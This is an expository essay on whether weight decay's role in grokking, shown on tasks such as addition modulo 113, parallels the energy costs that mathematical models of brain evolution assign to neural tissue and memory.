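# Weight decay in grokking and the energy cost of brains: how far the comparison holds

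## Grokking, weight decay and the energy cost of brains

Some neural networks show a pattern called grokking during training. They first fit their training data perfectly but fail on new examples. Only much later, with no change in the data, do they begin to answer new examples correctly too. One explanation attributes this mainly to weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks the network's parameters slightly at every step. According to this explanation, the network drops its memorised answers because storing them takes larger parameters than computing them by a rule, and weight decay penalises large parameters.

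Biologists make a similar-looking argument about brains. Nervous tissue uses a lot of energy, and an animal that does the same task with less energy has more left for growth and offspring. Whether the similarity goes beyond a general outline depends on the details of both arguments, starting with what a network is and what its training rewards.

### Addition modulo 113

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes them step by step to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers on a set of examples, the training data. Researchers hold back other examples, the test data, to check whether what the network has learned also applies to them.

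Much of the work on grokking uses modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Modulo 113, a sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Each of the two numbers runs from 0 to 112, which makes 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, few enough for researchers to test a network on every pair not used in its training.

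Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs, about 3,830 of them. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, which stack many such layers. Each number entered the network as a separate symbol, and nothing indicated that 5 lies between 4 and 6, so the network had to learn any arithmetic from the examples. Every training step used the whole training set, so each step was one epoch, a full pass through the training data. Training accuracy soon reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%. In a run with almost the same set-up, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, recorded perfect training accuracy by step 200 but good test performance only by step 6,000.

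*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), the first report of grokking, describes a more extreme case. A two-layer transformer trained on division modulo 97, with half of all possible equations as training data. Its training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other equations barely moved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. The paper also compares changes to the training procedure on another task, combining permutations of five objects. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the number of examples the network needed compared with most of the alternatives.

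Power and colleagues report in their appendix that the million-step run used no weight decay, a choice they made to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. In Nanda and colleagues' set-up, however, networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (the general name for methods that discourage overfitting). So grokking does not strictly require weight decay, even if weight decay is the most dependable way to get it, and any account built on it is incomplete.

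### What training rewards and what it charges for

For each pair of inputs the network produces 113 numbers, one for each possible answer. These are logits: scores that a standard formula then turns into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The answer with the highest logit is the network's answer, and accuracy counts nothing else. Training works on a finer measure, the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over the D training examples. Write o(y) for the logit of answer y and y* for the right answer. For a single example the loss is then

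cross-entropy = log(1 + Σ exp(o(y) − o(y*))), with the sum running over all wrong answers y.

A network that gives every answer the same logit has a loss of log 113, or about 4.7.

This formula explains why training does not stop once every answer is right. Suppose the right answer's logit exceeds every other logit by the same margin m, so that the loss is log(1 + 112e⁻ᵐ). A margin of 5 gives a loss of 0.56, a margin of 10 gives 0.005, and a margin of 20 gives about 0.0000002, although accuracy is 100% in all three cases. Varma and colleagues prove that for any classifier with perfect training accuracy, multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 widens every margin and so lowers the loss. Because the loss never quite reaches zero, scaling up the logits always lowers it further, though by less and less, and the easy way to do this is to enlarge the parameters.

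Weight decay pulls the other way. Let θ stand for the list of all the network's parameters. The parameter norm, ‖θ‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares. A norm penalty is any term in training that charges for the size of the parameters, and weight decay is the usual one:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. In plain gradient descent, each step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, over a distance that depends on the learning rate η. The penalty contributes −ηλθ to that step, so it shrinks every parameter by the fraction ηλ. Nanda and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, which gives a shrinkage of 0.1% per step. Unopposed, this would halve every parameter in about 700 steps, and they trained for 40,000. A parameter keeps its size only if it helps to lower the cross-entropy enough to offset the shrinkage.

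A penalty on the squared norm is equivalent to weight decay under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), as *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) notes, but most grokking experiments with transformers use AdamW, which rescales each parameter's gradient step and applies the shrinkage separately. The same λ can therefore have very different effects in different experiments. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the best λ was 0.001 for a simple layered network under SGD and 5.0 for a transformer under AdamW, a 5,000-fold difference. The study attributes this to the training method. The two networks also differed in architecture, so the method may not explain the whole difference, but the gap is still a good reason not to compare λ values directly across experiments.

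### Two circuits in one network

A circuit is a mechanism inside a network that computes its output from its input. The weight-decay explanation of grokking involves two circuits. The memorising circuit stores the answers to the training examples and fails on new ones. The generalising circuit computes the rule behind the data, so it also answers new examples correctly. Either can produce perfect training accuracy. Nobody knows in detail how the memorising circuit works. Varma and colleagues write that they do not understand its algorithm, and they measure it as what remains of the logits after subtracting the generalising circuit's share.

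The generalising circuit is a different matter, because Nanda and colleagues worked out what it does. It adds numbers by trigonometry, in three steps.

In the first step, the network turns each input number into an angle, like a position on a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. It represents the number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where the dial's frequency w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Adding 1 to a moves the pointer by k marks, so by 14 marks if k is 14. The network places the number b on the same dial.

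Next, the network adds the angles. Its middle layers combine the cosines and sines according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The result is the position of a + b on the dial. Wrapping around takes no extra step because a full turn brings the pointer back to where it was, so 150 and 37 share a position.

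Finally, the network computes cos w(a+b−c) for each candidate answer c and uses it in the logit for c. This value is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 for every other candidate.

A single dial would barely separate the right answer from the wrong answer on the next mark, which scores 0.998 against 1 for the right answer. The network therefore uses several dials with different values of k and adds up their scores. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number just above it scores about −2.

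The evidence that the network works this way is strong. A weighted sum of those five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, which means the other components were slightly harming performance. However, this algorithm is one of several generalising circuits for the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that later researchers named it the "Clock" and found that other training settings lead to different mechanisms.

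The circuit behind the sudden jump in test accuracy grows slowly. Nanda and colleagues found that the network memorised the training data for about the first 1,400 epochs. From then until epoch 9,400, the trigonometric circuit formed and the sum of the squared parameters fell, while training and test loss stayed flat. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers disappeared, test loss dropped and the sum of squares fell steeply. Nanda and colleagues conclude that weight decay drives the change. Their finding that networks with less weight decay take much longer to grok supports this conclusion. The fall in the sum of squares would not establish it alone, since it could be a by-product.

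Pearce and colleagues made the trade-off easier to see in a simpler task. Their network received thirty random binary digits and had to determine whether the first three contained an odd number of ones. While it was memorising, it relied on all thirty digits. As it began to generalise, the parameters attached to the 27 irrelevant digits shrank almost to nothing. Just before the switch, the training loss rose slightly, as the network fit the training data a little less well in exchange for smaller parameters. The penalty in that experiment was based on the absolute size of each parameter rather than its square, so it was closely related to the usual weight decay but not identical.

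### What a brain costs

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, compared with 2 to 10% in other vertebrates, according to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011). The review *Synapses* gives the brain's mass as 1.4 kg in a 70 kg adult, and its oxygen use as 49 of the 250 millilitres that the body takes up each minute at rest. Little of this energy use depends on what the brain is doing at the moment. *The restless brain* reports that a mental task often adds less than 5% to the resting level.

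The metabolic cost of a tissue or an ability is the energy an animal spends to build, maintain and use it. An animal has limited energy to divide among growth, maintenance and reproduction, so energy that goes to the brain is not available for offspring. Natural selection therefore favours a larger brain, or a new skill that needs more brain tissue, only where the extra food or better chance of survival yields more descendants than the same energy would have yielded elsewhere.

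Herculano-Houzel mentions that a shortage of energy could limit how large brains become, particularly in primates, and could also favour economical wiring, nerve-cell shapes and neural codes, which do the same work with less energy. The comparison with grokking needs this second effect. It also needs the economical solution to be the one that copes with situations the animal has not met before. The human brain's 20% share of the body's energy use does not show that.

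### Where the comparison comes from

The link between grokking and evolution goes back to *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), by Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They trained small networks under many combinations of learning rate and weight decay and sorted the results into four phases. In "comprehension", the network generalises within 1,000 steps of fitting the training data. In "grokking", it generalises later than that. In "memorization", it fits the training data but does not generalise within the allotted 100,000 steps, and in "confusion" it does not fit even the training data. They call the first two phases together a "Goldilocks zone", and in the abstract they compare it to "intelligence from starvation" in Darwinian evolution, where scarce resources lead to more efficient solutions.

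The remark is a single sentence that the rest of the paper does not develop, and it concerns the whole zone rather than grokking in particular. Liu and colleagues regard grokking as an undesirable phase that seems to come from badly tuned settings, and in their transformer, strong dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) eliminated the delay in generalisation. If scarcity explains anything here, it explains why networks generalise, and grokking happens when the scarcity is too mild to make them do so quickly. The paper does not identify the scarce resource. Weight decay is a candidate, but so are the learning rates and the capacity of the part of the network that turns internal representations into answers. Some weight decay clearly helped their transformer generalise, but their simplest model did not need it.

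Other experiments also show that a moderate amount of weight decay works best. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), tiny networks learning addition modulo 10 grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 90% at λ = 0.1 and in none at λ = 1.0. This pattern is weak evidence that weight decay and limits on a brain's energy share a mechanism, because many things work best in moderation.

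The idea reappeared in *Intelligence from hunger*, a June 2023 talk by Liu (2023), whose slides again place learning between too few resources and too many. The slides mix natural selection, which acts over generations, with hunger, which acts on one animal within its lifetime. Some refer to evolution and to pressures such as predators and climate, while another cites research on how neurons that drive hunger affect the development of an animal's brain. Training a single network is not obviously a model of either process.

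The remark about starvation lacks a mechanism. Varma and colleagues offer one based on parameter norm alone, without appealing to biology. They argue that the generalising circuit has a higher circuit efficiency, which means it produces larger logits for a given parameter norm. Once both circuits answer the training examples correctly, training can therefore lower the total loss further by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the other. They acknowledge that parameter norm is only one of the constraints on a network, and they consider the cases of grokking without weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation.

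Together, the mechanism and the remark suggest that weight decay is the metabolic cost of a neural network, and that memorised answers are the equivalent of tissue whose benefit does not justify the energy it uses. This idea goes further than either paper. It can be right only if the norm penalty plays the same role as metabolic cost does in models of brain evolution.

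## Mathematical models of brain evolution under an energy budget

In the simplest model of how brain size evolves, a brain makes some offspring possible and costs the animal others. Let x be brain size, and let V(x) be the number of extra offspring that a brain of that size makes possible, for example through better feeding. Let c be the number of offspring an animal gives up in order to feed each unit of brain. Natural selection then favours the size that maximises

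V(x) − cx

At the best size, the gain from a little more brain equals its energy cost, so V′(x) = c, where V′ is the slope of V. If V(x) = 12√x, for instance, the slope is 6/√x, so the best size is 1 when c is 6 and 0.25 when c is 12. Whenever returns diminish as the brain grows, as they do here, a higher energy cost makes the best size smaller.

Weight decay leads to a condition of the same form. A parameter settles where λ times its size equals the rate at which enlarging it lowers the cross-entropy. The comparison works at this level of abstraction, but so would a comparison between almost any two things that have benefits and drawbacks. The biology enters through c, which depends on how the animal gets its energy and what else it could do with it.

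### Ways to pay for a larger brain

Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis in 1995. They argued that a better diet allowed human ancestors to manage with a smaller gut, which, like the brain, uses a lot of energy, and that the energy saved went to the brain. *Through Time and Across Traits* classes this as an account of what made enough energy available for brain growth, which leaves open what drove that growth.

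The expensive-brain hypothesis, which Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik put forward in 2009, allows more ways to meet the brain's energy needs. According to *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, an animal can devote less energy to its gut or take in more energy overall. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* adds that the animal can also devote less energy to growth or reproduction. It also points out that an animal cannot reduce its brain's energy use during a famine, so the energy supply in the worst season may matter more than the average.

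The evidence for a trade-off between brain size and gut size is mixed. Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates, and corrected for fat-free body mass. According to *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress*, they found that species with larger brains did not tend to have smaller guts, or smaller versions of any other organ that uses a lot of energy, but did carry less fat. In the cichlid fishes of Lake Tanganyika, however, *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* reports that species with larger brains have smaller guts, larger eggs and more parental care. Both results are correlations across species, which are relevant to where the energy came from but give little evidence about why a larger brain was worth having.

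Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, write the energy budget as an equation:

H × Q = 103 × (body mass without the brain)^0.75 + 6 × 10⁻⁹ × N

In one model, the energy an animal gets from foraging (hours per day times kilocalories per hour) has to cover its daily needs, which depend on its body mass and its number of neurons. By the model's figures, a 110 kg gorilla with 33 billion neurons needs 3,695 kilocalories a day. If it weighed 100 kg, the same food could support about 60 billion neurons, roughly the number inferred for *Homo erectus*. The paper concludes that foraging success limited the brain much more than body size did. This conclusion assumes that foraging success does not depend on body size, an assumption absent from the earlier model to which the paper responds.

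An energy-budget equation like this shows which brains an animal has enough energy to support. It has no term for what neurons do, so each neuron in the equation only adds to energy use, and the animal that used the least energy would have no neurons.

### Skills that bring in energy

González-Forero, Faulwasser and Lehmann (2017), in *A model for brain life history evolution*, supply the missing term. In their model the brain learns and remembers skills for getting food, and the food provides the energy for building and running the brain. They follow a female from birth and divide her body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. The energy she uses at rest goes partly to the upkeep of existing tissue and partly to growth:

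resting energy = upkeep + growth

Each kilogram of tissue needs a fixed amount of energy for upkeep. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, sets the brain's upkeep, B_b, at 313 megajoules per kilogram per year, or about 10 watts per kilogram. Ordinary body tissue needs 30 megajoules, about a tenth as much. The energy left after upkeep is available for growth, and the animal's genes determine how she divides it among the three kinds of tissue at each age.

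The brain spends a constant share of its energy, s_k, on skills for getting food. Learning one more unit of skill costs E_k, once. Remembering it costs B_k per year for as long as she keeps it. With x_k for her skill level,

rate of learning = (s_k × brain energy − B_k × x_k) / E_k

Memory takes what it needs, and learning gets the rest. The model has no separate charge for using a skill.

Skill pays because it determines how much of the maximum possible energy she obtains:

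fraction obtained = competence / (difficulty + competence)

Competence rises with skill. Difficulty depends on the environment, and the mother's help reduces it early in life. When competence equals difficulty, the animal gets half the maximum energy, and that maximum rises with body mass. González-Forero and colleagues used numerical optimisation to find the division of growth energy that yields the most offspring over a lifetime. They kept the risk of death constant and made the birth rate proportional to the mass of reproductive tissue.

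### How much skill a brain can hold

Once the brain has stopped growing, it uses energy only for upkeep, which comes to B_b times its mass, x_b. Skill rises until remembering takes up the whole share reserved for skills and nothing remains for learning. Setting the rate of learning to zero gives the level at which skill stops rising:

x_k = s_k · B_b · x_b / B_k

The 2024 paper uses s_k = 0.5 and a memory cost of 50 megajoules per terabyte per year. A brain of 1.3 kg then uses about 407 megajoules a year, spends half of that on skills, and can hold 203/50, or about 4.1 terabytes. If the memory cost doubled to 100, the same brain could hold only 2.0. (The terabytes come from the unit in which González-Forero states the memory cost and are not a measurement of human memory.)

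The learning cost E_k does not appear in the formula because it affects only how fast skill approaches its final level. At the paper's value of 250 megajoules per terabyte, the gap between current and final skill halves about every three and a half years in a brain of constant size. Doubling E_k would stretch this to about seven years. The memory cost is closer to weight decay than the learning cost is, because weight decay also recurs for as long as the network keeps a parameter.

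González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, consider this formula more general than the model's other results because it follows from little more than energy accounting. It could explain why brain size correlates weakly with cognitive ability across species. But it predicts proportionality only if s_k, B_b and B_k are the same in all the animals compared, and a species that used less energy to store skills would break the pattern. Oddly, the formula also implies that a brain whose tissue takes more energy to maintain (a higher B_b) can hold more skill, because a constant share of whatever energy the brain uses goes to skills.

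The closest analogue of circuit efficiency in this model is 1/B_k, the amount of skill that a unit of energy can maintain. In the weight-decay account of grokking, a network can move from a low-efficiency circuit to a high-efficiency one. An animal in this model cannot make a similar change, because B_k is constant.

### Why costly memory can favour a larger brain

In the simplest model, a higher cost always meant a smaller brain. González-Forero and colleagues found the reverse for memory: up to a point, raising B_k produced a larger adult brain. Rearranging the formula shows how this can happen:

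x_b = B_k · x_k / (s_k · B_b)

The brain size an animal needs equals the energy required to maintain each unit of memory, B_k, times the amount of memory, divided by a constant. If B_k rises by 20% and the optimal skill level, measured as the amount of memory, falls by only 10%, the optimal brain is 8% larger (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). Skill falls by a smaller percentage than B_k rises because an animal cannot feed itself without skill.

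If the energy required rises past a certain point, the animal can no longer acquire enough skill to support a large body, and it does best to reproduce early with hardly any growth of body or brain. Harder environments favour larger brains up to a point, beyond which they favour almost no brain. Highly effective skills also reduce the optimal brain size, because a little skill is then enough.

When memory requires more energy, the amount of memory falls, as the simplest model would predict, but the tissue that supports it grows. Whether energy requirements make brains economical therefore depends on which requirement rises and what one counts as a saving. Weight decay is simpler because it penalizes a network's parameters directly.

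### Fit with human growth

González-Forero and colleagues ran the model with two assumptions about how competence rises with skill, one using a power function and the other a steeper exponential function. They compared the results with data on human females:

| | Power | Exponential | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at maturity (years) | 9.9 | 9.7 | 7–13 |
| Age at adulthood (years) | 23.4 | 17.3 | about 17 |
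| Start of brain growth (years) | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| End of brain growth (years) | 7.2 | 7.3 | about 17 |
| Adult body mass (kg) | 53.2 | 67.8 | 51.1 |
| Adult brain mass (kg) | 1.02 | 1.53 | 1.31 |

The power version predicts nearly the right body mass but a brain about a fifth too small. The exponential version predicts a brain 17% too large and a body a third too heavy. In both versions, the brain doesn't grow in the first two years of life, which is plainly wrong for humans. González-Forero and colleagues suspect that the model underestimates the energy small children use, or that the error comes from leaving out social life. The predicted age at which brain growth ends is harder to judge because the observations disagree. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite classic studies in which children reach at least 90% of adult brain size at five to seven years, and newer imaging work in which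 brain volume peaks at about twelve.

The agreement on body mass and maturity is weaker evidence than it looks, because González-Forero and colleagues set eight of the model's parameters, including the energy costs of learning and memory, by trying values until the output roughly matched human growth. Thirteen others, including the energy costs of the tissues, come from published measurements. They also had no measured relation between skill and the fraction of food obtained, so they borrowed a formula from contest theory. The result about costly memory therefore shows what could happen under an energy budget. It doesn't establish that remembering human skills takes enough energy for this to have happened, and the paper notes that few data exist on how much energy a brain uses to retain a skill such as toolmaking.

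### Brain size as a by-product of selection on fertility

The 2017 model assumes that evolution has already reached the best strategy. González-Forero's 2024 version follows evolution as small mutations spread through the population one after another, and it also includes social life. In the run that represents *Homo sapiens*, females face 60% of their food challenges alone, 30% in cooperation with a partner and 10% in competition between groups. Their adult brains evolve from about 0.6 kg to about 1.3 kg. Two conditions cause the increase: animals face many challenges alone, and returns to learning diminish only slowly, perhaps because a culture always offers more to learn. Cooperation disfavors large brains because an animal can rely on its partner's skills.

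In this version, the risk of death is constant and the birth rate depends only on the mass of ovarian follicles that are close to releasing an egg, so selection does not act directly on brain size. A female with a larger brain but the same follicles would have the same number of offspring. Brain size evolves only because mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life, through the energy that skills bring in. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the human brain in the model a spandrel, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's term for a by-product of selection for something else.

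By the same definition, skill at getting food is also a by-product. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles concede that the absence of direct selection on the brain is perhaps trivial in hindsight, because it follows from how the model defines survival and fertility. If a larger brain also helped a female to escape predators, selection would act on it directly. When indirect effects are included, a larger brain in the model typically raises fitness early in the run and slightly lowers it near the end.

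The brain's upkeep has no term of its own in the fitness formula and affects fitness only through the energy left for growth, whereas weight decay is a term in the loss. Energy costs alone do not determine how the brain evolves. When González-Forero ran the *Homo sapiens* conditions with a small-bodied ancestor, the brain disappeared.

Model runs for six species of *Homo* end close to the brain and body sizes in the fossil record, but some follow unlikely paths. Neanderthal brains reach their final size within about 1.1 million years, sooner than the fossils indicate, and the brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before it settles. Of the 26 parameters, 12 come from data, and the modellers chose the values of ten others at least partly to fit human growth or the sizes of the species, so ending near the right sizes is only weak evidence for the model. An earlier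 study concluded that selection on brain size itself must have driven the increase, but it assumed that selection on other traits was irrelevant. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point to genes that affect both the brain or skull and the reproductive system. These genes are consistent with the by-product account, but also with other explanations, and the two researchers call that account relatively uncertain while it rests on a single model.

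### Inherited answers and learned ones

All these versions represent skill as a single quantity. Remembering a unit of skill takes the same energy whether it is an isolated fact or a rule that covers many cases, so an animal cannot save energy by replacing facts with a rule. Models of when animals should learn come closer to the choice between memorising and generalising, because they compare two ways of meeting the same challenges.

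Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, give an animal a memory with m slots, each of which can hold the response to one challenge, such as a particular predator or food. Inherited responses permanently fill g of the slots. The other m − g are free for learning, and the animal forgets a learned response if the challenge does not come up again within m − g steps. With N_s equally common challenges, the average payoff is

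f(g) = P_I · π_C + (1 − P_I) · [P_L · π_L + (1 − P_L) · π_U]

The chance that an inherited response covers the challenge is P_I = g/N_s. P_L is the chance that the animal remembers a learned response when it has no inherited one. An inherited response is always correct and has payoff π_C, a learned response has payoff π_L, and a guess has payoff π_U, where π_C ≥ π_L ≥ π_U.

Suppose an animal has 20 memory slots, and the payoff is 1 for an inherited response, 0.9 for a learned one and 0.5 for neither. Suppose also that challenges come in groups of five that rarely change. An animal that uses every slot for learning has nearly always met the current challenge within the last 20 steps, so it averages about 0.90 however many challenges exist. An animal with 20 inherited responses also averages 0.90 if there are 25 challenges, but only 0.60 if there are 100. Learning has this advantage only when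 challenges recur soon enough. If any of the 100 could come up at any step, the learner would average 0.57, slightly less than the animal with inherited responses. Dridi and Lehmann find that the share of memory that should go to learning generally rises with the number of challenges.

In this model, a slot used for learning cannot hold an inherited response. As in grokking, a fixed list of answers becomes less worthwhile as the number of cases grows. But the learner also keeps a list, which it rewrites as it goes, and it has to guess at every challenge it has not met recently. It therefore never generalises the way a network does when it has learned to add.

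Other models include an explicit penalty for learning. In *Trust your gut*, animals live through good and poor periods for food. Those that learn about the food supply by full statistical inference have twice the survival penalty of those that rely on their own energy reserves, and those with a fixed bias have none. Learning is worthwhile when the supply changes by a large amount fairly often, or by a small amount rarely. In most other conditions, relying on reserves does almost as well, usually within 1%. In the simulations of *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, even a small penalty for learning made learned behaviours become innate over the generations.

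In these models, learning uses more energy than fixed responses do, so a higher energy penalty favours fixed responses, and learning evolves only if the environment makes it useful enough. In *A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning*, for example, learning tends to evolve when the environment changes more often or more drastically. Weight decay is supposed to have the opposite effect in modular addition, favouring the general rule because storing the answers requires larger weights. A penalty favours whichever solution incurs less of it, and that need not be the more flexible one.

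A flexible response can also evolve without saving energy. In *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, simulated organisms evolved responses that suited a range of environments, even though this flexibility put them at a disadvantage and selection did not favour it. The outcome depended on how fast they adapted relative to how fast the environment changed. Fast adapters specialised in each new environment, while those too slow to keep up evolved a general response that gave them higher fitness across all the environments.

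## Mathematical models of grokking under a norm penalty

A theory of how weight decay causes grokking has to explain why the rule should incur a smaller penalty than the stored answers. It also has to explain why a network that already gives every right answer on its training data goes on to learn the rule, and why this happens so late. Varma and colleagues argue that three conditions are enough:

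- The task has a generalising circuit as well as a memorising one.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

Efficiency is meant to explain why the network ends up with the rule, and slowness why it does not start there.

### The price of a logit

The logit a circuit produces per unit of norm changes as the circuit grows, so its efficiency is awkward to express as a single ratio. Varma and colleagues instead compare the norm, P, that each circuit needs to produce logits of a standard size (1 in their simulation). A lower P means a more efficient circuit.

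They also need to know how the norm grows with the logit. Take a simple layered network with κ layers, no constant terms, and units that output zero whenever their input is negative. Doubling every parameter doubles the effect of every layer, so the output grows by a factor of 2^κ. Running this backwards, a circuit that has to produce a logit of w needs parameters w^(1/κ) times as large as those that produce a logit of 1. Weight decay charges for the squared norm, which is

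cost = (w^(1/κ) · P)²

Varma and colleagues use κ = 1.2, with P = 1 for the generalising circuit and P = 2 for the memorising one. For a logit of 10, the norm penalty is then about 46 for the generalising circuit and about 186 for the memorising circuit.

### A simulation with two circuits

To check that the three conditions produce grokking, Varma and colleagues built a model with almost nothing else in it. Two fixed lookup tables represent the circuits. The generalising table supports the right answer on every example, while the memorising table supports the right answer on training examples and a wrong one on test examples. Training can only scale each table's output, so two logits describe the model's state, g from the generalising table and m from the memorising one.

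The model also needs a way to make one circuit learn more slowly. Each of the two logits is the product of two factors, and gradient descent changes each factor in proportion to the size of the other, so a pair that starts small grows slowly. In both pairs, one factor starts at 0. The other starts at 1 for the memorising table and 0.005 for the generalising table, so on the first step the memorising table's zero factor moves 200 times as far as the generalising table's.

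With these settings the model groks. It first fits the training data by memorising, and the generalising logit becomes noticeable only around step 2,500. The generalising logit then replaces most of the memorising logit, test loss drops, and the total norm falls.

Varma and colleagues then removed the conditions one at a time. When they raised the generalising table's P from 1 to 4, making it less efficient than the memorising table, it never took over and test loss stayed high. When they kept the generalising table efficient but gave both tables the same starting values, test loss fell together with training loss, so the model generalised without the delay that defines grokking.

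The simulation shows that the conditions are sufficient for grokking in a model built to contain them. Varma and colleagues present it as a check of sufficiency, not as a prediction of how real networks behave. A real network has to build its circuits from shared parameters, and no single parameter sets the strength of one circuit.

### Why some memorisation can survive

The training loss in this model depends only on the total g + m, since both tables agree on the training examples. Weight decay decides how to divide the total. For a total of 10, the cheapest division minimises

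g^(5/3) + 4m^(5/3), with g + m = 10

where 5/3 is 2/κ and 4 is the memorising circuit's P². One might expect the more efficient circuit to supply everything, at a cost of 46. But a mix of 8.9 from the generalising circuit and 1.1 from the memorising one costs only about 43.

This happens because the norm each circuit requires rises ever more steeply with its logit. At g = 10, one more unit of generalising logit requires about 7.7 more norm, while the first small amount of memorising logit requires almost none. Moving some of the total logit to the memorising circuit therefore reduces the total norm, until a small increase in either circuit's logit would add the same amount of norm. That happens when g^(2/3) = 4m^(2/3), or g = 8m.

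This depends on κ being below 2. At κ = 2 the penalty is proportional to the logit, at 1 per unit for the generalising circuit and 4 for the memorising circuit, so the penalty is lowest when the generalising circuit supplies the whole logit. Above 2, each additional unit of logit adds less penalty the more a circuit already supplies. With κ = 3, the penalty would be 4.6 for the generalising circuit alone and 8.6 for the mix of 8.9 and 1.1.

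Varma and colleagues prove the general result for any number of circuits, provided that all of them produce the same logits on the training data. If κ is 2 or more, the lowest loss gives everything to the most efficient circuit. If κ is below 2, each circuit's share is proportional to

P^(−2κ/(2 − κ))

At κ = 1.2 the exponent is −3, so a circuit with twice the P contributes an eighth as much to the logit, which agrees with the calculation above. The theorem also applies to the run where the generalising table had a P of 4. Even at the lowest possible loss, that table would supply only a ninth of the total logit, too little to outweigh the memorising table on test examples.

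It is unclear which case applies to real networks. Taken literally, κ is a number of layers, so no network has a κ of 1.2, and any network with two or more layers should have its lowest loss when it uses only one circuit. Varma and colleagues leave the question open, though some of the networks they trained did settle on a mixture. The theorem also identifies the lowest loss without showing that gradient descent reaches it. When κ is above 2, the penalty rises most steeply at zero, so a tiny generalising circuit would add more penalty than it saved, and the network could keep memorising even though a better solution exists. Varma and colleagues mention the possibility that the memorising circuit always prevails in this case because it develops first.

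### What keeps the rule growing after memorisation

The total of 10 was an arbitrary choice. In training, the total settles where a slightly larger logit would lower the cross-entropy by exactly as much as it raised the penalty. With 113 possible answers and λ = 0.005, the formulas give these values for a model that only memorises and for one that has found the best mix:

| | Memorising only | Best mix |
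|---|---|---|
| Total logit for the right answer | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| Squared norm | 113 | 35 |
| Cross-entropy on training data | 0.066 | 0.017 |
| Penalty | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Total loss | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The mix is better on every measure. It even fits the training data more closely, because its logits require less weight norm per unit, so the optimum under the norm penalty has larger logits.

The same calculation explains how a model that has memorised everything can still learn. The memorising logit stops growing at 7.4, where any further increase would add more to the norm penalty than it would take off the cross-entropy. At that point, the cross-entropy would still fall by about 0.063 per extra unit of logit. The generalising circuit is so small that growing it adds almost nothing to the penalty, so this remaining gradient acts on it at nearly full strength. Its factors grow exponentially,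 at a rate proportional to the gradient, but they start out tiny. Test accuracy does not improve until g overtakes m.

If λ is ten times smaller, the memorising logit reaches 9.6 and the leftover incentive drops to about 0.0075. The generalising circuit then grows roughly eight times more slowly. In this model, the network discovers the rule sooner with weight decay because the decay keeps memorisation from fitting the data too well.

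### The critical dataset size

So far the memorising circuit has been less efficient by assumption. Varma and colleagues derive this from the number of training examples, D.

Adding one example to a training set of D examples should not make a network more efficient. If the larger dataset led to a network with a smaller norm and equally good logits, that network would also have been the better solution for the original D examples, and training should have found it already. Efficiency can therefore only stay the same or fall, depending on whether the network already answers the new example correctly. A generalising circuit does, so it needs no change or additional norm, while a memorising circuit almost never does and becomes less efficient because it has to store another answer.

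With only a few training examples, say fewer than five, storing the answers takes very little weight norm, so memorisation should be more efficient than generalisation. As the dataset size D grows, the memorising circuit gets steadily less efficient, while the generalising circuit's efficiency stays the same. The two are equally efficient at the critical dataset size. The network should grok if D is well above this size, but if D is well below it, the network should keep its memorised answers however long it trains. A task with few possible inputs may never reach the critical size, even if the training data include all of them.

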